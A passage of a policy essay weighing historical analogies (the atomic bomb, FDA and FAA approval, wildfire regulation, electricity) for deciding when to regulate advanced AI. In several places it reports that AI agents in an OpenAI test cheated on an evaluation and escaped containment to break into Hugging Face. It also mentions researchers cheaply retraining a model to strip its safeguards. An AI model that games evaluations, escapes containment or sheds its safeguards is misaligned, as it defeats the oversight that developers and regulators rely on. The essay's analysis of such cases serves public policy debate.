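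AI in 2026 resembles all three in some ways. Companies sell it everywhere, so it is far more widespread than nuclear technology was in 1957, but experts still dispute the worst danger, as they did in 1939. Hatz notes that earlier studies tended to focus on the 1940s and more recent ones on later treaties and inspections. She suggests that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can study it. Anyone who uses the comparison to set a deadline should therefore say which year they are comparing with the present and why.

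### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Schneier signed. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called reducing the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement concerns the severity of the risk rather than its urgency. Preventing nuclear war has been a global priority for eighty years, though no one has been able to say when such a war might happen, so a person could sign the statement without believing that AI laws have to pass this year.

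OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published the same month, called it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes the resulting proposal that the world would "eventually" need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This body would have the power to inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies use their systems.

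The history of the IAEA supports different start dates for work on an AI agency, depending on which event one counts from. Suppose the ten years in OpenAI's forecast were also the time left before unrecoverable harm, so that *H* is 2033. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. If an AI agency also took twelve years to create, work on it should have begun in 2021. If it took only four years, as the IAEA did after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, work could begin as late as 2029.

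Even the later date is optimistic, because the danger was not under control when the IAEA opened. The agency was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted, and the superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of weapons. Some countries that had received help with peaceful nuclear programs later made bombs.

The IAEA can track a physical material, uranium. Several of the proposals Hatz reviews would take a similar approach to AI by controlling the advanced chips that developers need. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. And once somebody publishes a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can run it without the chips that trained it.

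Control over a scarce input may also not last. In 1946 experts thought uranium ore was rare enough for one authority to own all the important mines. By the 1950s geologists had found much more of it, which Summerscales says made the idea unworkable. If controlling chips works only while few factories can make the best ones and training needs huge numbers of them, governments have a reason to start early.

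### Sabotage, scorpions and gasoline

A more recent proposal relies on threats rather than inspectors. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under their proposal, no country would try to build superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to stop it with sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on its data centres.

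The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks this would work only if every major country believed that superintelligence was close, and that its rivals believed so too and would risk escalation to prevent it. Countries would also have to recognise an attempt to build it in time. He isn't confident that sabotage would gain more than a few months.

Nuclear history supports his doubts. The threat of mutual destruction deterred countries that already had the bomb from using it. Preventing a rival from getting a new technology is more like the attack on the Soviet nuclear programme that some American generals wanted before 1949, which never happened. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans didn't know where the Soviet facilities were, overestimated their own lead, and had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. The public was also tired of war. If a government relied on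 rivals to stop a dangerous AI project, those rivals might hesitate for similar reasons.

If the threat did work, it could give lawmakers more time by moving *H* further away. But people would first have to make the big AI projects visible, agree on which ones are alarming, and put data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend. Much of that requires rules, so deterrence is hardly a substitute for early regulation.

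*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a September 2026 column by Andreas Kluth, begins with Oppenheimer, who in 1953 compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. The situation is frightening but can be stable, because players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate. Kluth thinks AI is changing too quickly for that kind of learning.

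Kluth prefers the image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither wants a fire, but either could start one by accident. With AI, Kluth says, the matches have begun to spark by themselves and to build new matches. He attributes the image to the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, though people usually credit the astronomer Carl Sagan.

The scorpions could sit in their bottle for decades, but the gasoline room could catch fire in any year, so waiting is never safe. If the chance of a fire is 1 percent a year, a government that takes three years to act runs a risk of about 3 percent over that period. If the matches improve and the yearly chance rises from 1 percent to 2 and then to 4, the three-year risk is about 7 percent. Kluth gives good reasons to prefer the gasoline image, but we can't get the percentages from either image.

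Zaidi and Dafoe give another reason to doubt that AI rivals will settle down like scorpions. They point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. They see no obvious level at which more powerful AI would stop being an advantage, so a country that is ahead has less reason to stop.

Kluth admits that his metaphors no longer hold if AI systems become players themselves, because they may not share the human wish to avoid catastrophe. He concludes that people must stay in control and that AI should go no faster than human speed. That would require an agreement to slow down, with each side checking on the other, much like what failed in 1946.

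### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. He worried that it might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, which would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance.

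The reaction could spread only if burning air heated the air around it faster than it lost energy. Three years before the first test, the physicists did more calculations and concluded that this couldn't happen. It had seemed possible only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions.

This part of nuclear history helps most with the timing of AI rules. A rule that nobody may run a dangerous test until they have shown it to be safe doesn't depend on a forecast of *H*, because it applies whenever a developer is ready, whether next month or in twenty years. Modern nuclear regulators work in a similar way. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends "affirmative safety" for AI, which would require developers to show that their risks are below limits set in advance.

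The wartime check was far from ideal, though. Ord notes that secrecy prevented outside review and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be possible. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately, and another could have looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed.

A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, expecting a yield of 5 or 6 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing. It contributed a great deal, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout harmed people far from the test. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) is glad that the mistake was about lithium and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

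Suppose a safety calculation finds no risk, but there is a 1 percent chance it contains a serious mistake, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The real risk is then at least 1 in 10,000. That might be fine for an ordinary machine, but it is alarming if everyone on Earth is at stake.

AI developers have no such calculation for predicting whether a new system will try to escape, so a law that demanded such proof today would either stop the most advanced work or lead officials to accept weak evidence as proof. A more workable rule might require outside experts to review the plan for a risky training run or test before it starts. It could have covered the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

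### Where AI differs

Critics of the comparison say that AI has many uses and a bomb has only one. This is a good reason not to ban AI, since the world would lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up bombs. But nuclear technology also had peaceful uses, and the planners of 1946 hoped to allow them by giving countries "denatured" uranium that nobody could turn into a weapon, which turned out to be impossible to make.

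Some people similarly hope that developers can publish AI models with the dangerous abilities locked away. Nielsen cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars retraining a published language model to give more help with making pandemic viruses. If other people can remove the safeguards that cheaply, a safety rule has to apply before a company releases the model.

Private companies also develop most AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons in this respect, because private companies run many reactors under strict rules. But Congress didn't let American companies own reactors until 1954, and then only with a licence, so the rules existed before the industry did. AI companies are already becoming entrenched in the way Collingridge warned about. This makes nuclear-style licensing harder to copy,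 but it is also a reason to start sooner.

Software is harder to find than a uranium plant. But in a study of arms control that Hatz includes, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if inspectors focus on chips and people develop the methods in advance. Even those who want a treaty later therefore need to start developing these methods now.

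Finally, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like Hiroshima has settled the question. This is a serious reason not to expect the kind of consensus that existed in 1945. It is a much weaker objection to a comparison with 1939, when Fermi and Szilard also disagreed. The disagreement also matters more for how strict the first rules can be than for when to start work on them.

### Restraint or a crash programme

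Fear of a German bomb led Szilard to try to stop physicists from publishing and, a few months later, to ask the president to support work on uranium. People who talk about AI can use his example to argue either for withholding research or for government support of it.

Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* compares people who expect human-level AI soon to Szilard, whose early alarm others dismissed. Its author, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects the American government to end up running a superintelligence project of its own. In 2024 a US government commission called for an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Both treat the matter as extremely urgent, but what they want to hurry is development. (Talk of an AI race raises the same problem, and a later section takes it up.)

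*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that pausing AI would make little difference in the long run. Without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, but several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. That might have been better, and the essay doesn't assume it would have been worse. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength between the superpowers among the few conditions that might have made control possible, since neither side would have had a lead to protect.

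The Manhattan Project also shows that a crash programme can rest on a mistaken fear. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the British and American effort, but the German programme never came close to building one. Ord finds it surprising how little the British and Americans spied on that programme before the Allied landings in France in 1944. A government that wants to rush to superintelligence because it believes a rival is about to build it should first find out whether the rival is really close.

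Wanting to build AI quickly doesn't have to mean postponing rules. The Manhattan Project physicists were under great time pressure, but before testing the bomb they still calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

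## Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and cars: rules written after disasters

The Manhattan Project physicists made one safety calculation before one test, but drug companies and aircraft makers have to show that each new product is safe before they sell it. Many people think AI companies should have to do the same. They argue that a powerful AI system could hurt at least as many people as a bad drug, so it makes little sense to test the drug and not the AI.

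Such a rule, like the one for dangerous tests, doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. But somebody has to write it first, and most of the regulators people want to copy got their powers only after many deaths.

### What drug and aircraft regulators require

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, calls this kind of system "approval regulation". A firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments.

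In the United States, a company with a promising drug first studies its dosing and toxicity. It then runs several phases of clinical trials with thousands of patients and sends all the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A team of experts there has 6 to 10 months to decide, and the FDA keeps monitoring the drug after approval.

An aircraft maker takes its design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two agree on tests to show that it is safe. The company loads prototypes with weight, exposes them to extreme conditions and flies them. If the results satisfy the FAA, the company may build and sell aircraft of that design, but it also needs a production certificate, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes as approval to manufacture duplicates.

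The comparison with aircraft makes AI look safer than it is in one respect, because AI models can be copied quickly. Building a fleet takes years, so a fault that the FAA missed may show up while only a few aircraft are flying. A company can give millions of people the same AI model on the day it is approved, along with any fault the regulator missed.

*Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. In January 2025, 67 people died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. The record is still excellent, but it follows about a century of learning from crashes.

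### "An FDA for AI"

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on the FAA, though the phrase "an FDA for AI" is popular. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission, which would depend on its security measures and its estimates of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release. The developer would plan an experiment to meet each one and could release the model only after passing them all.

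In September 2026, after new details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, the Los Angeles Times ran the column *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us*. In it, Stuart Russell argues that AI is a product like any other, and that governments can pause its release until there is reasonable certainty that it won't cause harm. He thinks companies could make their systems safe but have no incentive to, and that criminal and civil liability would give them one. The columnist adds that nobody would let Boeing sell tickets for a six-winged jet before finding out whether it could fly.

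Of Russell's two proposals, approval can stop a dangerous product from reaching anyone, while liability makes the company pay after the product causes harm. Liability can still prevent harm if executives fear having to pay, but it gives little protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody alive to sue it.

The FDA comparison briefly seemed likely to become American policy. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release risky models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The draft that leaked later that month was voluntary. Companies that took part would give the government 90 days of access to new models before launch, and the draft ruled out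 any mandatory licence. Trump still postponed the order on the day he was due to sign it, saying it "could have been a blocker".

*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) argues that the draft had little in common with the FDA. The National Security Agency would have tested models in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian agency created by Congress, and people can comment on its rules and challenge its decisions in court. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order Trump signed in June reduced the 90 days to "up to" 30. In July, Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, told reporters that there would be no formal licensing.

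Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same White House, thought licensing had arrived anyway. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that the administration had revoked public access to one of Anthropic's models soon after the order, and that OpenAI was apparently limiting another model to a few companies at the government's request. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials, knew what a model had to do to pass. He expected officials to refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard. The White House finished a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

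This is a serious defect, because a drug company knows in advance roughly what its trials have to prove. A government can announce an approval system quickly, but it may need years to work out the tests, so people who want licensing eventually have a reason to start on the tests now. *Certified Safe* reaches a similar conclusion. Its urgent recommendations are better evaluation methods, clear conditions for release and ways to track computing power.

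### Air traffic control and crash investigation

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, wants "an international, open monitoring system". Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that his proposal would legally require all AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could watch in real time. Academics, auditors, charities and rival companies could then point out anything alarming. The journalist Stephen Witt, who interviewed Kokotajlo, compared the idea to air traffic control.

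Air traffic controllers need to know where an aircraft is and where it is going, but they don't have to judge whether it is well designed. A government could demand the equivalent information about AI without first agreeing on what makes a model safe, so Kokotajlo's system could start sooner than an FDA for AI. But controllers can also order a pilot to turn, whereas in the plan as reported, people who saw a dangerous training run would only start a conversation about it online. The system would also need somebody with the power to stop a run.

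Witt also suggests copying the investigators who go to the site of every American plane crash, collect evidence and publish what they find. Infobae's *Esto es realmente grave* (2026), a Spanish translation of his essay, describes how OpenAI brought in two outside research groups to report on the Hugging Face break-in. Their report was valuable, but OpenAI chose to invite them, whereas an airline can't refuse a crash investigation.

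Crash investigation improves the next aircraft and does nothing for the passengers on the last one. It suits dangers that leave survivors and wreckage.

### How the rules came about

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a popular drug for infections. The company checked its flavour, appearance and smell, then shipped it around the country without testing whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out almost all its inspectors to collect the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died. The agency had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because Massengill had sold it as an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol.

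In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and companies didn't have to prove that the drug worked. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects around the world, Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials of both safety and effectiveness.

| Technology | Disaster | American law | Years from first wide use to the law |
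|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfa drugs | A liquid form of sulfanilamide kills more than 100 people in 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | About 2, from 1936 |
| Thalidomide | More than 10,000 babies worldwide are born with severe abnormalities, including 17 in the United States | Kefauver-Harris amendments, 1962 | About 5, from its launch in West Germany in 1957 |
| Airliners | Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | About 30, from the late 1920s |
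| Cars | About 50,000 people a year are dying on American roads by 1966 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | 58, from the Ford Model T in 1908 |

The last column depends on the starting date chosen. Companies had sold untested medicines for generations before 1937, so counting from the first sulfa drugs makes Congress look quicker than it was. Aviation regulation looks slower than it was, because aircraft had needed some federal certification since 1926. The 1958 law created a stronger agency with control over the airspace.

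Unlike drugs and aircraft, cars don't need government approval before they are sold in the United States. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government can test the cars later and order recalls. Drugs and aircraft are therefore better precedents for requiring approval before release, while cars are a better precedent for minimum standards. Cars are also a warning about how many deaths people will get used to when they happen a few at a time.

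Congress had done much of the work on these drug laws before the poisonings and the birth defects got them passed. It had been arguing over a drug bill since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. The 1938 law took five years to pass, and only about eight months of that came after the deaths.

The 1938 law then helped to protect Americans from thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed it, kept asking the company for more evidence that it was safe, so it never went on general sale in the United States. (The 17 American cases include babies whose mothers got the drug in other ways, such as from doctors who had received trial supplies.) When Kelsey held the drug up, she was worried about nerve damage and didn't yet know that it caused birth defects. This is the best historical argument for approval before release, because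 the rule protected people from a danger that nobody had predicted.

### California's power lines

America's nuclear regulator could act within months of the Three Mile Island accident because it already had power over every reactor. California also had a regulator when power lines began causing deadly wildfires, but effective rules took more than ten years. Researchers have studied the wildfire case for lessons about AI safety standards, because a few companies create much of the risk, the risk grew quickly, and for a long time nobody knew how large it was or which precautions worked.

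In 2007 equipment belonging to San Diego Gas & Electric started a fire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes. The next year, campaigners asked California's Public Utilities Commission to make electricity companies report every fire their equipment started, instead of only those larger than 100 acres. They also asked for maps of the most dangerous areas and plans for extreme winds. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest company, opposed the reporting rule and the maps. The commission adopted the reporting rule in 2014 and required the maps in 2018.

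In 2012 the commission told the other two large companies to write fire prevention plans but let PG&E decide whether it needed one. PG&E decided it didn't and submitted a six-page summary. About 15 percent of its territory was at high risk of fire that year, and the share more than tripled by 2019. From 2008 to 2018 the commission employed no specialists in wildfire prevention.

In 2017 PG&E's equipment started 17 of 21 major fires in Northern California, including fires that killed 44 people. The state legislature then required detailed safety plans, the first due in 2019. In November 2018, before those plans took effect, an old PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

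The plans weren't very good at first. In 2020 regulators found "serious deficiencies" in all of them but approved them anyway, reasoning that otherwise they would have no plan to enforce. PG&E largely didn't follow its 2020 plan, and regulators didn't publish their review of its compliance until February 2023. Experts on the system nevertheless think it has greatly reduced the danger.

This makes Three Mile Island a less reassuring precedent. A regulator with legal powers but no experts may still need a decade, so anyone who assumes that *L*, the time it takes to write and enforce a rule, is three years should check who would do the work. Regulators also hesitate to punish companies that everyone depends on. California can't easily refuse a safety certificate to a company its residents rely on for electricity, and governments may face the same problem with AI companies.

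The case also tests liability, the other half of Russell's proposal. Since 1999 California's private electricity companies have had to pay for the damage from fires their equipment starts, even when they aren't at fault. San Diego Gas & Electric responded to its 2007 fire and the resulting lawsuits with many precautions that nobody had ordered. PG&E faced the same liability but continued to spend too little on maintenance, partly because it could keep the savings as profit. In 2019 it filed for bankruptcy, facing claims of up to $30 billion. Liability seems to have worked best on a company that had just had a disaster, so it may be less useful for preventing a first one.

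### Should anyone rely on the same pattern?

Common Dreams quotes Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, as saying that history suggests "we're not going to do anything" until AI starts killing people. He also said that it would be much better to start acting before then.

This is plausible as a forecast, but the table makes it look more certain than it is because it leaves out laws that came before a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) agrees that strict oversight has usually followed serious accidents, but gives the 1926 aviation law as an exception. Industry leaders supported that law because they thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential unless the government made them safer. The early airline business is a fairly close precedent for today's AI companies asking for regulation, which Witt describes as unprecedented.

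One can also expect governments to wait for deaths before regulating AI without thinking it is safe for them to wait. After the earlier disasters, inspectors could collect the poisoned medicine, manufacturers could withdraw thalidomide, and Congress could still pass a law. If Tegmark is right that the first serious AI failure could be unrecoverable, governments' long record of learning from disasters is a reason to worry, because they acted only after people had died.

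Someone who thinks AI accidents will be more like bad drugs can reasonably accept some delay. But even that person should want a bill ready, as Congress had in 1937, and a regulator with a few experts, which California lacked.

### A drug has a defined use

An application for a new drug names a disease, a dose and a result to measure, such as how many patients are alive after five years. People use a general AI model to write letters, diagnose illnesses and break into computers, often in ways its developer never considered, so no single result would show that it is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that one check before release isn't enough, because developers keep updating their models.

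A drug can't learn what its trial will measure, either. AI developers can train a model to do well on a particular test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were themselves cheating on an evaluation. Keeping the test secret helps, but perhaps not always. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulated market with six AI developers and 13 tests, and compared public tests with private ones. Privacy narrowed the gap between scores and how well the models served their users on most tests, but widened it on a few. (They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction.)

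According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the phrase "an FDA for AI" obscures that AI is a general-purpose technology used in many products. This is a good objection to requiring the equivalent of clinical trials for every product with an AI feature. It has less force against the proposal in *Certified Safe*, which would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, although smaller models could also be dangerous.

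The comparison with aircraft has a similar problem, which aviation engineers face themselves. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that they can check ordinary flight software against strictly defined requirements because the same input always produces the same output. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, work by statistical inference, and nobody has an equally dependable way to check them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that aviation standards expect developers to finish and document one phase at a time, while neural network developers keep going back to change the data and retrain. If aviation regulators can't yet certify a neural network in a cockpit by their usual methods, they have no finished method for others to adopt.

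Supporters of approval could answer that the burden of proof should be on developers because nobody can currently show that the most advanced AI models are safe. An aircraft maker that can't show a component is safe has to leave it out. This position is consistent, but as long as no developer can provide such proof, requiring it amounts to a ban. Supporters should defend it as a ban, including the lost benefits, rather than as a routine check.

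Even a workable review could be slow. An FDA review takes 6 to 10 months, which is short compared with the years a company spends developing a drug, but developers often replace an AI model within a year. A faster review would have to rely more on the company's own testing, which is also risky. *Frontier AI Auditing* blames the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, partly on regulators who had let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

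### Dangers that arise before the sale

The European Union's 2024 AI Act borrows much of its structure from product-safety law. The developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must check it against a list of requirements before putting it on the market, much as a toy maker does. Maas, in his review for the Institute for Law & AI, shares the worry of Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors that product law can miss risks that arise during development. He adds that it can miss harms to fundamental rights that don't look like consumer injuries.

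The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, is an example of the first problem. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. But it also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, including risks from development. It is less clear how far this covers a model that a company uses only internally.

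Drug law already addresses a version of this problem by requiring an American company to get FDA clearance before it first tests a new compound on people, usually years before it has anything to sell. People who want an FDA for AI usually mean the approval required before sale, but the clearance required before human testing is closer to what would have applied to OpenAI's test.

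## Comparisons with electricity, the internet and social media: reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

American factories began buying electric motors in the 1880s, but the big gains in output came in the 1920s. People who expect AI to spread the way electricity did think governments have decades to adapt. Others want laws now because they compare AI to social media, which reached billions of people while Congress was still holding hearings about it. Both sides also cite the internet of the 1990s.

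### Why electric factories took forty years

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first owners to switch to electricity mostly swapped the engine for a big motor and kept the shafts. According to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises work by the economic historian Paul David, this produced almost no measurable gain. The gain came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them.

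The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Computers showed a similar delay. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

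A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot but still bills by the hour and has three people check every document is like a factory owner who switched to electric power but kept the old drive shafts.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for expecting the same delay with AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology people can control, rather than something like a separate species. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. A year later, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

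Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion.

Each stage faces delays. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument. Their clients need a reliable tool, which takes longer to build. Then people have to learn to use it, firms have to reorganise, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Developers also need to see a product in use before they can improve it, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades. Narayanan therefore expects AI's transformative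 effects to unfold "over decades".

In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This claim matters most for regulation because it implies that governments would have many chances to step in between a breakthrough and its effects, even if breakthroughs came quickly. The essay tells readers not to judge its forecast by whether a new model impresses or disappoints, since the forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

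They mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks of any kind. Narayanan's examples include a free press and fair labour markets. He also wants governments to help people adopt AI, for instance through training and open data. He opposes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. He thinks nonproliferation would make shocks more sudden when they came, presumably because people who had never dealt with powerful AI would have built no defences against it.

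### How fast is AI spreading?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI the fastest-diffusing technology in human history, because hundreds of millions of people were using it within a year or two of release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

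They are less convincing about a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They say growth then slowed sharply, with only about 200 million users a year later. But Sam Altman testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* hearing (2025) that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so growth had picked up again.

Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) finds that only a small minority of American firms had adopted it, mostly large ones and those in fields such as information technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the figures support more than one interpretation. Fast uptake could mean that the old barriers to adoption are lower. The lack of economy-wide gains could mean that AI is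 spreading slowly, or that it is on the early, flat part of a curve that later rises. Electricity also had a long flat period, so the lack of gains doesn't show that AI will stay minor.

The same review describes the best argument that AI will spread faster than electricity did. A sufficiently capable system could learn on the job, adapt to an organisation and solve the problems that delay its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. This weakens the comparison a good deal for office work, but if an AI system designs a better hospital, somebody still has to build it and a regulator still has to approve it.

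### Harm can come long before productivity

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, the history of electricity is a poor reason to delay safety rules. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. In 1889 a lineman was electrocuted on wires above a Manhattan street, and the city began cutting dangerous wires down. Insurers, engineers and electricians published a national wiring code in 1897, a quarter of a century before factories saw large productivity gains. Waiting for electricity to raise productivity before setting safety rules would have left people with unsafe wiring for a generation.

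Slow adoption by careful organisations also does little to slow down careless or malicious ones. A hospital may need years of committee meetings before it gives an AI system access to its records, but a criminal can use AI to try to break into those records without anyone's approval. The hospital's slowness helps the criminal if it also delays better defences.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case for the thesis, because the agents escaped containment before OpenAI had sold anything. The guide had said that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent computers and a route to other people's networks is a kind of deployment. That would save the principle, but deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, so the decades that law firms need to reorganise would no longer protect anyone.

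The essay says that its economic and safety arguments overlap very little, and that a reader can accept one without the other. It seems best to judge them separately. The essay's account of why offices change slowly is persuasive, and most people who worry about AI takeover could accept it. A footnote concedes that the essay is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That would happen at AI companies, which need less persuading than anyone to adopt AI, so the usual delays may be shortest there.

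Some of the replies are weaker. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens, 2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes the better point that Narayanan himself foresees AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, which was never possible with electricity. The guide partly accepts the criticism of the name, saying that in an ideal world the title would have been "AI as Technology".

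Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against taking a midpoint between this view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They think that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong, so averaging the two forecasts would mislead a minister here too.

### Expecting superintelligence and still waiting

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, expects much greater change from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, and thought it would probably take five to ten years or a little longer. He nevertheless opposes most proposals to regulate AI now.

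Ball's reason is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices make it harder to choose differently later. His example is open models, which anybody can download and run. They might stop a few AI companies from becoming dangerously powerful, in which case a strict early law that eliminated open models would be a disaster. Or they might turn out to be terrible. Ball says he doesn't know, and he thinks legislators don't either. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the danger as fixing the wrong problem, with the wrong tools, through the wrong institutions. For example, a law might focus on rogue AI when the real problem was a company worth $50 trillion.

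Ball had seen an old rule backfire in government. Freedom of information laws let the public request official records, which can include the questions an official types into a chatbot. He says the young staffers he knows avoid this by using AI through their personal accounts, which leaves the public with less information.

Ball makes exceptions for transparency rules, whistleblower protections, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because these would help in almost any future. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. A year later he supported its lighter successor, SB 53, because he was impressed by new models that could reason and saw in them the evidence he had been waiting for.

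His position shows that a person can expect enormous changes from AI and still not want big rules yet. But his own forecast leaves little time. Five to ten years from that interview is 2030 to 2035. If the arrival of superintelligence were the point of no return and legislating took three years, work on the big rules would have to start between 2027 and 2032. (Ball would reject the first condition, because he thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity and that even a superintelligence would need time to change the physical world.)

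A company worth $50 trillion would also be much harder to regulate than today's AI companies, for the reasons Collingridge gave. Ball is right that a bad law can last for decades, but so can a dominant company. Rules with expiry dates would reduce the risk of a lasting bad law without adding much to the risk of a lasting dominant company.

### The 1990s as a success

At the 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz urged Congress to treat AI with "a light touch", as Washington had treated the early internet. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which deregulated the industry, and a 1998 law that suspended new internet taxes, initially for three years. Others who make this argument cite the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said that private companies should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

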